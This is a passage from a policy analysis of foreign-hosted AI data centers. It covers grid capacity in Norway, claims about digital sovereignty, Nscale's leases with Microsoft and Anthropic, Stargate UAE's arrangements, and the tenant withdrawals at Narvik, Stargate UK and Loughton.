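A host with alternatives also loses less when an American tenant leaves. The Middle East Institute thinks that the Gulf states could pursue their AI plans with Beijing instead of Washington, though this would take longer and be more complicated. Al Majalla's *Could China gatecrash the US-Gulf AI wedding?* points out that good Chinese models give Gulf developers bargaining power with American companies over prices and technology transfer. But the UAE gave up some of this option when it agreed to cut its AI ties with China, and a Chinese model does not replace a tenant that rents a gigawatt.

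Gulf states could also compete less with one another. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) advises them to build national capacity quickly and then connect it across the region. The institute envisions a network aligned with American companies, but governments that share a network could also agree on common terms for tenants. They would still have less bargaining power than oil producers, who can leave oil in the ground and sell it later. AI chips last only three to five years, by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's estimate, so a host that leaves a data hall idle for a year wastes a large part of the chips' working life.

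## The view that hosting makes a country more dependent

Some critics accept that the tenant controls the training and conclude that a country may be worse off for hosting the data center. They include scholars of digital sovereignty, British and Norwegian politicians, and journalists who cover the places where data centers are built. Few of them write specifically about data centers leased to frontier labs. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action*, for example, lists "gatekeeping of infrastructure" among the ways a few people hoard power through AI, but it applies this to the whole industry.

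Applied to leased sites, their criticism is that foreign companies take scarce grid capacity that domestic users need, that public services come to rely on models a supplier can withdraw, and that labeling ordinary foreign investment "sovereign" wins it public support.

### Scarce grid capacity

Norway offers the best evidence on electricity, because its state-owned grid operator, Statnett, publishes how much power data centers have requested. Kayser-Bril's *Despite plenty of renewable energy, data centers split Norwegian society* reports that Statnett has allocated capacity first come, first served. A developer applies for a number of megawatts, and Statnett reserves them if the grid has room. Later applicants must wait, even if the developer has not started building. In 2023 Nammo, Norway's largest ammunition maker, complained that a data center for TikTok had received power that Nammo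 needed to expand. Nammo has since started building a new factory.

In Norway, data centers drawing 800 MW had grid connections by November 2026, others had reserved 4,200 MW, and another 9,100 MW was in the queue, according to Statnett figures in Tveitdal (2026), *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre*. The whole country uses a little over 25,000 MW at its peak. The Norwegian Government's earlier strategy paper, *A data centre industry for a greener future*, put reservations at 2,691 MW and the queue at 4,390 MW. On 9 November, Statnett stopped making new reservations for data centers until 1 August 2027 at the latest (Enerdata, *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway*, 2026). Energy Minister Terje Aasland said it was no longer "desirable or possible" to supply every proposed data center, according to Norway's News in English's *New data center licensing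 aims to preserve power supplies* (2026).

The data center industry replies that most of the queue for grid access is speculative. Joining it costs nothing, as the head of the industry association points out in Valle (2026), *Datasenterindustrien om strømkøen*. The analysis firm DNV expects only about 12% of the projects that have asked for grid access to open within ten years and forecasts that data centers will use 13 terawatt-hours in 2035, according to Teige (2026), *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*. If the sites run at 70% of capacity on average, that use would require about 2,100 MW of capacity, less than half of what data centers have already connected or reserved.

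This is a good answer to fears that data centers will use up the Norwegian grid's capacity, but a weaker one to a factory owner stuck in the queue, who loses just as much time behind a project that never opens. Writing for the employers' federation NHO, Strandskog (2026) argues in *Datasenterkøen kan ryddes allerede nå* that a fee and stricter entry requirements could clear the queue within months. If so, much of the harm comes from Norway's own rules, which would favor anyone who applies quickly, Norwegian or foreign.

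Data center growth could also raise electricity prices. Teige reports that Menon Economics, a consultancy working for the government, calculated a possible increase of 5 to 11 øre per kilowatt-hour in 2035. Northern customers pay around 30 øre and southern ones about 100, by Kayser-Bril's figures. Menon's calculation probably overstates the increase because it assumes that nobody builds new power plants in response.

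The claim would be false at Narvik if no one else could have bought the electricity. OpenAI, Nscale and Aker pointed to low local demand and limited transmission capacity when they announced the project, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is teaming up with Nscale and Aker*. In that case a factory near Oslo would have lost nothing, because the power could not have reached it. In *Data Centre*, a commentary in High North News, Holm objects that other businesses in the north can now get no new power, and that the plans for Narvik would take energy equal to almost a third of the region's use. Both accounts may be right, since the surplus could have run out after the developers secured their power. A list of the northern applicants Statnett has turned away, with dates and megawatts, would settle most of this.

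The dispute will probably grow, because Nscale also wants to build a site of up to one gigawatt at Hemnes, in the same county. *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) reports that other applicants would have to drop out of the queue first. At Loughton, in Britain, the shortage of power hurt the data center itself.

### Public services and models that a supplier can withdraw

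In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford survey, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) conclude that OpenAI sells partner governments access to AI but not ownership of it, because they can't inspect or modify the underlying system. They report that OpenAI for Countries, which adapts ChatGPT for public services, had 18 partnerships in June 2026, about half of them involving a Stargate site. They expect those sites to serve only OpenAI's own models, and they warn of "no viable exit" if OpenAI becomes a country's only route to frontier AI.

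In a March 2026 debate, British MP Martin Wrigley suggested that technology is sovereign if a foreign power could not switch it off (Parallel Parliament, 2026). An OpenAI model in a British data center would fail this test, because OpenAI could withdraw the model while the machines kept running. A House of Commons committee later warned that Britain could lose access to AI "at a whim", citing American restrictions on Anthropic's models (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*).

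But a withdrawal of service would also hurt a country that hosts no data centers. A hospital in Leeds that relies on ChatGPT would lose it whether the servers were in Essex or Texas. To show that hosting increases dependence, the critics need evidence that a local data center leads public bodies to rely on one supplier more than they otherwise would.

Hosting could plausibly make a country more dependent by removing the main obstacle to adopting foreign AI products. A health ministry that refuses to send patient records abroad may accept such a product once it runs inside the border. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from Cambridge's Bennett School, observes that British public services already tend to choose established technology companies. British AI firms then lack the large early customers whose orders would let them grow, and in a few years the ministry could have fewer domestic suppliers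 to switch to.

Nobody seems to have measured this effect. Researchers could compare the share of AI budgets that public bodies spend on a single foreign supplier in host countries and in similar countries without a site. If the shares were about equal, hosting would not be the cause. A simpler test would be to time how long an agency takes to move one working service to another company's model. Changing the model may take only a few edited lines of code, as the ChinaTalk essay argued, but staff training and a system adapted to local data take longer to replace. Britain may not have the figures for either test. In a letter to the government, Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked whether it intended to start measuring how much of its public infrastructure depends on foreign cloud technology.

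### The word "sovereign"

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in Paris in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own "sovereign AI". Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports that sovereign AI sales bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares this market with earlier struggles over oil and warns that private suppliers may end up defining sovereignty on their own terms.

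*Sovereignty-as-a-service* (Grohmann and Costa Barbosa, 2026) examines how Microsoft, Amazon and Google presented their cloud programs in 2022 and 2023. It finds that the companies responded to regulatory pressure by turning sovereignty into a technical and legal feature they could sell. The paper draws on the economist Cecilia Rikap's idea of "intellectual monopolies", companies whose hold on knowledge gives them power over other organizations. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) similarly describes American companies as controlling technology "beyond ownership". That description fits leased data centers well, because a landlord can own every chip in the building without having any say over the model.

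Governments have not made the meaning of "sovereignty" much clearer. Britain's digital minister told Onwurah's committee that digital sovereignty had no single internationally recognized definition. In the March debate, Onwurah complained that the government's AI plan repeatedly mentioned "sovereign compute" without defining it. She also pointed out that choosing between Amazon and Microsoft would count as sovereignty under a definition in the parliamentary library's briefing. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* adds another possible meaning, based on the nationality of the chip maker, and the chip maker at Narvik is American.

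Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, said in September 2025 that Britain risked becoming "a kind of vassal state, technologically", according to The Week's *Is the UK government getting too close to Big Tech?*. He then joined the board of Nscale, which had promised to build the country's largest "sovereign" AI data center at Loughton. As a board member, he called the British debate "slightly dishonest" and said that nobody trains foundation models in Britain, according to City AM's *UK is of ‘marginal relevance’*. His criticism of the debate carries some weight because it undercuts his own company's marketing.

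These critics show that companies and ministers use the word "sovereign" loosely, but it is harder to show that the word wins support. A survey could test that claim by describing the same project to two groups and calling it "sovereign" for only one. If both groups liked it equally, the claim would fail. Norway's experience suggests that any effect wears off. In November 2025 the digitalization minister, Karianne Tung, laid the foundation stone at Narvik and said the site would safeguard national security. A year later her successor announced the pause.

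The label would be fair if the state had rights that an ordinary foreign investment does not bring. *Datasenter-forlik på Stortinget* (Sævold, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, five Norwegian parties with 140 of the 169 seats in parliament agreed to ask the government to study such rights. The studies would cover a share of computing capacity for Norwegian interests, national ownership of especially important sites, and rules to ensure the authorities know who owns a data center, who its customers are and what they use it for. The request for such rules suggests that the authorities often don't have this information. Teige reports that the vote is provisionally set for 11 December.

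### What the host gets in return

Tung promised jobs, tax revenue and more money for welfare, but data centers support few jobs once construction ends. According to Teige, the Norwegian research foundation Fafo found that two of the largest data centers for which it had figures each supported between 80 and 220 full-time jobs in operation, including those at customers and suppliers, and that large sites created the fewest jobs per megawatt. A data center might also take the place of other industry. Aker had planned to make hydrogen and ammonia near Narvik, and local critics accused it of abandoning industry that builds communities, according to Life in Norway's *OpenAI To Build Massive AI Data Centre In Northern Norway*.

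The tax benefit of hosting depends on what a municipality may tax. Two left-wing Norwegian parties want municipalities to regain the right to tax production equipment. If servers count as production equipment, the current rules exempt most of the value of a site like Narvik.

A stronger reply is that dependence can bring access to computing. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, many sovereignty programs have given local developers their first real access to GPUs, and most have kept sensitive data in the country. CSET adds that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. Norway or Britain could reasonably accept some dependence for these benefits, much as they do with foreign aircraft. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) recommends "managed interdependence" as the practical alternative to self-sufficiency.

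Supporters also argue that domestic demand could never pay for sites this large, and the spending figures support this. Britain's Sovereign AI fund has £500 million, roughly a tenth of what Microsoft agreed to pay over five years at Narvik alone. But this shows only that a very large data center needs a foreign tenant. A country whose own researchers and ministries need 20 MW could build a 20 MW site, run open models on it and keep the rest of the grid capacity. Clegg recommends open models, including Chinese ones, because they can run on domestic machines with no link to an American server.

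The best reply is that host countries depended on US cloud companies before the AI data centers came. Onwurah told MPs that Amazon has 40% to 50% of the British cloud market and Microsoft another 30%. Microsoft told Norwegian lawmakers that health services and power companies there already use its cloud (Teige). If a ministry already keeps its email, records and payroll with Microsoft, an AI data center adds little to what Washington or Microsoft could switch off. This considerably weakens the claim about public services, but it doesn't address the concern about factories waiting for electricity.

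### How the three views compare

| View | Who has power over training | What hosting does for the country | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control stays with the tenant | The lab, within limits set by Washington | Brings rent, some jobs and access to AI | A host that gets a lab to change what it trains |
| The host gains power | The lab directs, but the host can stop the work and bargain | Gives it leverage that grows with the lab's reliance on the site | A lab that leaves a large working site at little cost |
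| Hosting increases dependence | The lab and Washington | Uses up grid capacity and makes suppliers harder to replace | Spare power with no domestic buyer, and public services that switch models easily |

A country can gain leverage and become more dependent at the same time. In the earlier bargaining example, a country hosting 3,000 MW could demand concessions worth $28.5 billion. If its hospitals and ministries also ran on the lab's models, and losing them would cost the country another $20 billion, the concessions it could demand would fall by half that amount, to $18.5 billion. A government that wants leverage from its data center therefore has a reason to keep its public services off the lab's models, or at least to have a replacement ready.

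The three views disagree mainly on six questions:

- What do the contracts grant? A reserved share or a right to inspect would give the host more than rent.
- Who suffers when a tenant leaves? If the landlord quickly finds another, the host has less to fear from the lab.
- How far does US law reach? Washington may be able to cut off chips or models that are already abroad, whatever the host and the lab have agreed.
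- What does physical possession allow? The host might be able to do more than cut the power.
- What work do the labs do on site? A host can't interrupt frontier training at a data center that only answers users.
- What may investors decide? Gulf funds that own part of a lab might have influence there that they lack as landlords.

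## What the contracts give to landlord, tenant and host

Most leases between data center companies and AI labs are private. The fullest public account is the Form S-1 that Nscale, the landlord at Narvik, filed on 18 September 2026. US law requires this registration statement before Nscale can sell shares on the New York Stock Exchange, as it wants to do. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing contains the terms of the largest customer contracts and two years of audited accounts. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a Form S-1, so it is better evidence than a press release, though Nscale still has a reason to make its contracts look large and firm.

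The contract with the most public detail is Nscale's lease to Anthropic at Monarch, a campus in West Virginia. It has no foreign host, but Nscale is also the landlord at Narvik, and at both sites it buys accelerators and rents them to an American company.

### How an accelerator lease works

The parties often start with an agreement weaker than a lease, such as a letter of intent, which records a plan but usually doesn't oblige the customer to rent anything. In March 2026, Nscale (2026) announced a letter of intent to supply Microsoft with up to 1.35 GW at Monarch. Microsoft withdrew that summer, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*, and on 25 August Anthropic signed for about 460 MW in the first of three planned buildings.

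A lease then fixes the term, the price and the reserved capacity, which is the number of chips or megawatts the landlord must keep for the tenant. Anthropic's lease runs for six years, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*, and its payments could reach $44.6 billion. That comes to about $16 million per megawatt each year. Microsoft's abandoned plan would have used 1.35 GW for around 430,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. With the same number of processors per megawatt, Anthropic would get about 147,000 and pay a little under $6 an hour for each.

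Tenants usually owe rent on reserved capacity whether or not they use it. A lab therefore has a strong reason to keep the chips busy, but the landlord earns the same amount whatever the chips compute.

Nscale's contracts have an average term of 5.7 years, according to investor documents described in The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated that AI chips last three to five years. If so, the tenant has the chips for most or all of their useful life, and the landlord gets them back when they are old. A national company's ownership of the chips may therefore be worth less to its country than it sounds.

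The landlord has to pay for the chips long before it collects most of the rent. The tenant can prepay part of the rent, but the landlord usually must borrow as well, with the contract or the chips as security. In February 2026, Nscale signed a $1.4 billion loan backed by GPUs to finance clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and Britain (Nscale, 2026). In August, it closed about $3 billion in further loans for sites in Texas and North Carolina (Nscale, 2026). These are "delayed draw" loans, which the borrower takes in stages.

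A lender with this kind of security can normally claim the chips if the borrower stops repaying. Funds managed by PIMCO and Blue Owl, two American investment firms, helped lead the European loan. At a Norwegian site financed this way, those funds could have a stronger legal claim to the hardware than the Norwegian government.

Once the financing is in place, the landlord buys and installs the equipment. Nscale's contracts set delivery milestones and service requirements, with penalties for delay, according to *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nscale can't fully control whether it meets them. *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which supplies Nscale's chips and owns shares in the company, has no obligation to give it priority. Nscale's site at Glomfjord, Norway, was six months behind schedule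 in October because of cooling leaks, local regulations and construction delays.

Delays are expensive even without a penalty. If Nscale delivered all of Anthropic's capacity a month late, it would wait another month for about $620 million in rent, more than four times its total revenue in the first half of 2026.

Once the servers pass their tests, the landlord hands them over to the tenant. Under a bare-metal lease, the tenant's engineers install the operating system and the software that assigns work to the chips, and decide who gets an account. The landlord's staff typically keep a separate maintenance connection to each server to restart it or diagnose a fault. If the tenant buys a fuller cloud service, the landlord also runs some of the software, which gives its staff more access. It isn't clear which arrangement Anthropic chose.

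Some leases also let the tenant expand. Microsoft has an option to take another 700 MW from Nscale starting in 2027, according to Techzine's *Nscale signs mega contract with Microsoft for AI data centers*. An option binds only the landlord, which may have to hold land and power while the tenant decides how much it needs.

### Termination and exclusive use

Anthropic may terminate part of its agreement if Nscale misses a stated delivery deadline, according to EconoTimes. 李's *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO* cites a Bloomberg report that the agreement also sets strict standards for continuing supply, and that failing to meet them could end the contract. The two accounts leave it unclear how much Anthropic could cancel, but both describe exits that depend on Nscale's performance. Neither mentions a right to cancel if Anthropic needs fewer chips than expected, so Anthropic probably has to keep paying if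 demand for its models falls.

At a foreign site, a supply standard like this could shift the financial loss from a dispute between the lab and the host government onto the landlord. If Norway's government cut power to a data center to pressure the tenant, the landlord would fail to deliver the promised computing, and the tenant might be able to stop paying and leave. The landlord would then lose its income through no fault of its own, while still owing money to its lenders.

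Many commercial contracts have a "force majeure" clause, which excuses a company that can't perform because of events outside its control, such as a war or a government order. It might protect the landlord from penalties, though the tenant could still have a right to leave if the interruption lasted long enough. A government considering a shutdown would want to read this part of the lease, because it determines whether a shutdown would mainly hurt the lab or the landlord, which in Abu Dhabi is the UAE's own national company.

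An exclusive-use clause would stop the landlord from letting anyone else use the tenant's machines. This matters because customers who share hardware have more opportunities to attack each other's systems. Neither EconoTimes nor 李 mentions such a clause in Nscale's contracts. The tenant may not need one if it rents whole servers and controls the accounts, since nobody else could then run jobs on them.

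A broader clause could prevent the landlord from serving the tenant's rivals anywhere. Nscale's American customers don't seem to have obtained one, since Nscale is developing Glomfjord, in the same Norwegian county as Narvik, for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The landlord therefore has some choice over who rents its uncommitted sites, and this choice could matter to the host country as much as anything in an existing lease.

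### What Nscale has promised and what is running

Nscale reported $103.4 billion of active and contracted commitments on 31 August 2026. Microsoft and Anthropic account for $88.4 billion (about 85%). Up to $43.8 billion comes from Microsoft under several agreements that run through December 2033, and $44.6 billion comes from Anthropic for West Virginia.

This total covers payments over the full term of every contract, including those for buildings that don't exist yet. The Next Web points out that future revenue counts in full as soon as a customer signs. The amount of work that Nscale has started to deliver is much smaller, although it is growing quickly:

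| Date | Active contracts | Active and signed contracts | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $0.5 billion | $38.0 billion | 1.3% |
| 31 August 2026 | $2.6 billion | $103.4 billion | 2.5% |
| 12 November 2026 | $6.4 billion | $105.8 billion | 6.0% |

The chips show a similar gap. About 25,000 of the 461,000 GPUs under contract were active on 31 August, or roughly 5%. (Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, counts the 461,000 as additional to those 25,000, but Nscale's own label for the larger number is "active and contracted", which includes both.)

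Most of the missing capacity depends on money that Nscale doesn't have. Nscale had no binding financing commitments for the Anthropic project when it filed in September. According to Dina, the campus still needed at least $30 billion in November, about two-thirds of the maximum Anthropic would pay over six years. Nscale's total debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September.

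Nscale also depends heavily on a few customers. Microsoft supplied about 73% of its revenue in 2025, and a single customer that Nscale didn't name supplied 52% in the first half of 2026, according to 金融界's *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026). Other neoclouds have the same dependence. For example, Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Microsoft left the Loughton project in October, and *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) linked the cancellation to Nscale's chances of going public.

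Nscale can't easily refuse its main tenants, Microsoft and Anthropic. It needs their signed leases to persuade lenders, and their rent to repay the loans. If it interfered with a training run to win a concession, it would risk most of its order book.

#### How much of the capacity is in the United States

At least 43% of the contract value on 31 August was for US sites, because Anthropic's lease alone makes up that share. The true figure is higher because part of Microsoft's contract is also for the United States. Microsoft signed for about 200,000 GPUs in October 2025, according to Nscale (2025), and the plan then was to put about 104,000 in Texas, 12,600 in Portugal, and 75,000 across Britain and Norway.

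Adding the Texas chips to the estimated 147,000 for Anthropic gives about 250,000, or 54% of the GPUs under contract. This rough estimate assumes that Microsoft's Texas order hasn't changed. It is probably too low because it leaves out the North Carolina site and any other American customers.

The five facilities Nscale was running in September were all in Europe, according to Deutscher, and it shared four of the buildings with other organizations. But most of the future business of this British company, which promotes sovereign infrastructure in Europe, is in America. This weakens any single European host's leverage over Nscale. Norway could create problems for the company at Narvik, but its survival depends more on whether it can finance and finish a campus in West Virginia.

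### The same lease in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its own prospectus in October 2026, and it describes extensive obligations to Nscale, according to *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026). This helps to confirm Nscale's account. Nscale has a reason to overstate those obligations, since its investors want the customer to be bound to pay, but Anthropic has little reason to do so because its investors would prefer that it could leave cheaply.

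The obligations are still conditional. Nscale describes the payments as "up to" $44.6 billion, and Anthropic can cancel at least part of the agreement if the chips arrive too late. The full amount is therefore not certain revenue for Nscale, but the lease is not a free option for Anthropic either, as its own disclosure shows.

The lease is also much less important to Anthropic than to Nscale. According to a September headline at Wallstreetcn, Anthropic had secured $517 billion of computing in eleven months. Nscale's contract would be less than a tenth of that, while Anthropic accounts for 43% of the value of Nscale's contracts. If Monarch failed, Anthropic would lose capacity it had planned to use, but Nscale might not survive.

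The public learned about these terms, including those in Anthropic's prospectus, mainly because both companies wanted to sell shares. G42 has published nothing comparable about Abu Dhabi.

### Who does what in Stargate UAE

The partners in Stargate UAE announced in May 2025 that G42 would build the one-gigawatt data center and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

It is less clear who rents what from whom. Oracle could rent the building from G42, install its own chips and sell the computing to OpenAI. Or G42 could buy the chips and rent out complete, working machines, as Nscale does. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips, but that Oracle may buy some of them.

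Who owns the chips matters most if the relationship between Oracle and G42 breaks down. If Oracle owned them, it could try to remove them when it left, and G42 would keep the building and its very large power supply. If G42 owned them, it would keep the hardware, but it would have paid for the chips and might need American permission to offer them to someone else. The word "operate" in the announcement doesn't establish who owns the chips, because a company can run machines it doesn't own.

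The published terms reserve the campus for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. Neither the Commerce Department nor OpenAI announced that a fixed share of Stargate UAE's one gigawatt would be reserved for the Emirati government.

People who talk about the UAE's reserved capacity usually mean G42's fifth of the planned chip imports, which comes from a different agreement. If those 100,000 chips a year were Blackwells, each year's chips would have almost exactly the computing power that Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE's first phase of 200 MW. G42 could use them itself, in the Emirates or elsewhere.

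But the quota is preliminary, and it lets G42 buy chips without giving it a right to use OpenAI's. It is a separate question what G42 could train with the chips it buys, and what conditions Washington attaches to the licenses.

Norway's share is even less certain. OpenAI, Nscale and Aker promised to work toward priority access for Norwegian users at Narvik, but they didn't say how many chips or hours that would mean. Microsoft then became the tenant, and the other three companies' statement of intent doesn't bind it. In December 2026, Norwegian parties agreed to study a national share of computing capacity, which suggests the state didn't already have one.

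#### Which terms are public

Nscale has disclosed the value of its contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic, their delivery conditions and some of the ways they can end. The locations and GPU numbers for Microsoft come from Nscale's announcements and the trade press. Reporters published several details about Anthropic's lease before Nscale filed.

The public knows much less about the other agreements:

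- **G42's contracts with OpenAI and Oracle.** The companies have announced roles and a total capacity, but not the rent, the term or the conditions for leaving.
- **The agreement between the US and the UAE.** Both governments have described parts of it. The import quota and G42's share come from press and analysts' reports.
- **The export licenses for Abu Dhabi.** The Commerce Department hasn't published their conditions.
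- **Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI at Narvik.** Neither company has said how much of the site OpenAI will use or whether Microsoft can reassign the chips.

The account below of who holds which powers rests on the known terms, and these gaps are large enough that an unknown clause could change it. For example, a side agreement could let Emirati officials inspect the machines in Abu Dhabi or guarantee them computing time during an emergency.

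### Who holds the three powers

The tenant's side controls training. None of the reported terms lets a landlord or a host government choose the data, approve a training job or decide how a model should behave. Nscale promises to deliver a certain amount of computing by a certain date, and the rent doesn't depend on what the tenant computes. Computing contracts usually forbid illegal uses, which may give a landlord a narrow veto, but not over an ordinary training run.

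At Narvik, Microsoft holds the lease, so it can presumably decide whether the chips go to OpenAI, its own researchers or other cloud customers. OpenAI decides what to train or run on any chips it gets. A Norwegian official who wanted to influence a model would have to persuade OpenAI, which has no known contract with Norway or Nscale for the site.

All three parties have some power to stop a training run, but the consequences of using it differ greatly. The tenant can stop its own job at any time, although it still owes the rent. Nscale's staff could switch off the servers, but Nscale would then fail to meet its service requirements, owe penalties and perhaps lose the contract. Nscale could also stop a run unintentionally if it ran out of money.

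The host government can stop the work without relying on the lease. Norway and Britain aren't known to be parties to Nscale's contracts, so they would break no promise in them by changing the law or ordering a shutdown. This makes the government freer than the landlord, but it also leaves the government with no contractual right to warn the tenant, inspect the work or demand a smaller change before ordering a shutdown. In the UAE, the government and the landlord are harder to separate, because Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42 and is also the national security adviser. An Emirati shutdown could look like a public order or like a breach of contract by the landlord, and the lease may treat them very differently.

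The lab keeps the model's weights. Owning a server doesn't give a landlord rights to the files a customer stores on it, just as owning an office building doesn't give a landlord rights to the tenants' papers. No reported contract term entitles Nscale, G42 or a host government to a copy of a model during or after the lease.

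## What happened when tenants withdrew in Norway and Britain

Customers pulled back from three of Nscale's European projects in 2026. OpenAI and Nscale failed to agree on a lease at Narvik, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, and Microsoft left Loughton. These cases offer limited evidence on how easily a lab or cloud company can leave a host country and whether a landlord can replace one that does, because no customer had chips running at the site it pulled back from.

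### Narvik

When OpenAI, Nscale and Aker announced Stargate Norway in July 2025, they planned 230 MW of capacity, with another 290 MW possible later, and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. OpenAI presented itself only as a possible "initial offtaker", but others described its role more firmly. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had "agreed to be an anchor customer" (*OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal*, 2025). In November 2025, Eidum named OpenAI and Microsoft as "two key clients" in a Norwegian university's article about its own agreement with the developers (*UiT and Aker Nscale to collaborate on major AI initiative*).

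Only Microsoft had signed a contract by then. In October 2025, Nscale planned to install about 75,000 GPUs for Microsoft in Britain and Norway. Subtracting the 23,040 intended for Loughton leaves about 52,000 for Narvik. Nscale planned to run 104,000 similar chips on 240 MW in Texas, so Microsoft's 52,000 would need about 120 MW, or half of the Norwegian site's capacity.

OpenAI wanted roughly the other half, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz, but it and Nscale couldn't agree on terms. On 14 April 2026, Nscale announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 additional Rubin processors at Narvik. If these need as much power per chip as the ones Nscale had planned for Microsoft in West Virginia, they will use about 94 MW. That would bring Microsoft's total to around 214 of the 230 MW, leaving only about 16 MW that OpenAI could still rent directly.

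It isn't clear how long Nscale spent looking for someone to take OpenAI's half, because news of the failed talks and of Microsoft's new order came out together.

Fenstad's September 2026 article in the Norwegian trade press, which called OpenAI the customer at Narvik, was wrong or at least out of date. The article was about a construction contract and mentioned OpenAI in passing, without a source. By then OpenAI said it planned to rent through Microsoft, and it had no lease at Narvik. It also had no chips to use there, as Baxtel expects the site to begin operating only in 2027. OpenAI may still use the site later if Microsoft gives it some of the capacity.

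Within a year of the first announcement, the Narvik project's ownership and management had changed, as well as its main customer. In March 2026, Aker gave up its half of the joint venture and became Nscale's largest shareholder, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. Nscale said in April that it would manage Narvik alone, but by July it had brought in Nordkraft to help run the site, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale, Nordkraft Form Venture to Run Narvik AI Data Center* (2026).

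### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025, around the time of President Trump's state visit to Britain. The company was again cautious, writing in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. At the power per chip planned for Texas, 8,000 GPUs would need about 18 MW and 31,000 about 72 MW. OpenAI wanted to use the GPUs to run its models for customers that care about jurisdiction, such as public services, banks and national security agencies. It named only one location, Cobalt Park, near Newcastle.

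On the same day, Nscale (2025) announced that it would deploy up to 58,640 GPUs in Britain. These included 23,040 for Loughton and all 31,000 that OpenAI might eventually take. The customers for those two projects, which accounted for 92% of the total, have since pulled back.

OpenAI paused its UK Stargate project on 9 April 2026, after planning to take the first chips in the first quarter of that year. It said it would move forward when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, but gave no timeline. It also said it would keep hiring in Britain and working with the government on AI in public services, according to The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026).

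The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied that it was still working with OpenAI and other companies and would keep trying to create "the right conditions for investment", but it offered no new concession. Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow science minister, accused the government of courting big technology companies for headlines while neglecting British start-ups.

Little was under way at Cobalt Park when OpenAI paused Stargate UK. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that the site already had about 35 MW of data centers, but nobody had applied for planning permission to add more. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, the Guardian reported in July that OpenAI had apparently never visited the site before announcing the project. AInauten's summary of the same investigation, *OpenAI’s apparent failure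 to visit key site raises questions over UK investment*, adds that neither OpenAI nor Nscale seems to have met the local authorities, although Nvidia appears to have visited in February 2026.

The investigation also examined the £30 billion of investment that ministers had promoted. Of this, £10 billion was Blackstone's money for a separate data center. The other £20 billion was an estimate of what the site would need, and no partner had committed the money.

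*Google Secures Capacity at Nscale Facility in West London* (Oladimeji, 2026) explains that Google's data center is separate from the ones OpenAI had been expected to use in Britain. Some reports nevertheless suggested that Google had replaced OpenAI, and ITPro said Google would rent the capacity that OpenAI had left open. No company is known to have taken OpenAI's place at Cobalt Park.

### Loughton

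Microsoft's commitment at Loughton was firmer. Nscale promised Microsoft 50 MW, expandable to 90 MW, with 23,040 Nvidia GB300 processors arriving in the first quarter of 2027 to support the Azure cloud service in Britain. Former prime minister Keir Starmer had called Loughton the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre", and Microsoft was its only publicly announced customer, according to *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026).

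The obstacle was electricity. Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026) quotes a July 2026 report from The Next Web that the £2 billion site couldn't get power. By late September, the expected wait stretched into the 2030s, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). Even prefabricated data halls need a grid connection. Nscale planned to use some prefabricated units, which can arrive within months, whereas a conventional data center takes two to three years to build, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*.

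Microsoft confirmed on 19 October that it had pulled out. It said the decision concerned "a single site" and that it remained committed to Nscale (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said it would look for other sources of power. Loughton's chips made up only about 12% of the roughly 200,000 that Microsoft had ordered from Nscale in October 2025.

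Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft left an agreement it had already made, after learning that Nscale couldn't supply the computing on time. Late delivery is a common reason for ending a lease, so Loughton isn't evidence that Microsoft could cheaply leave a working site.

### What Norway and Britain had committed

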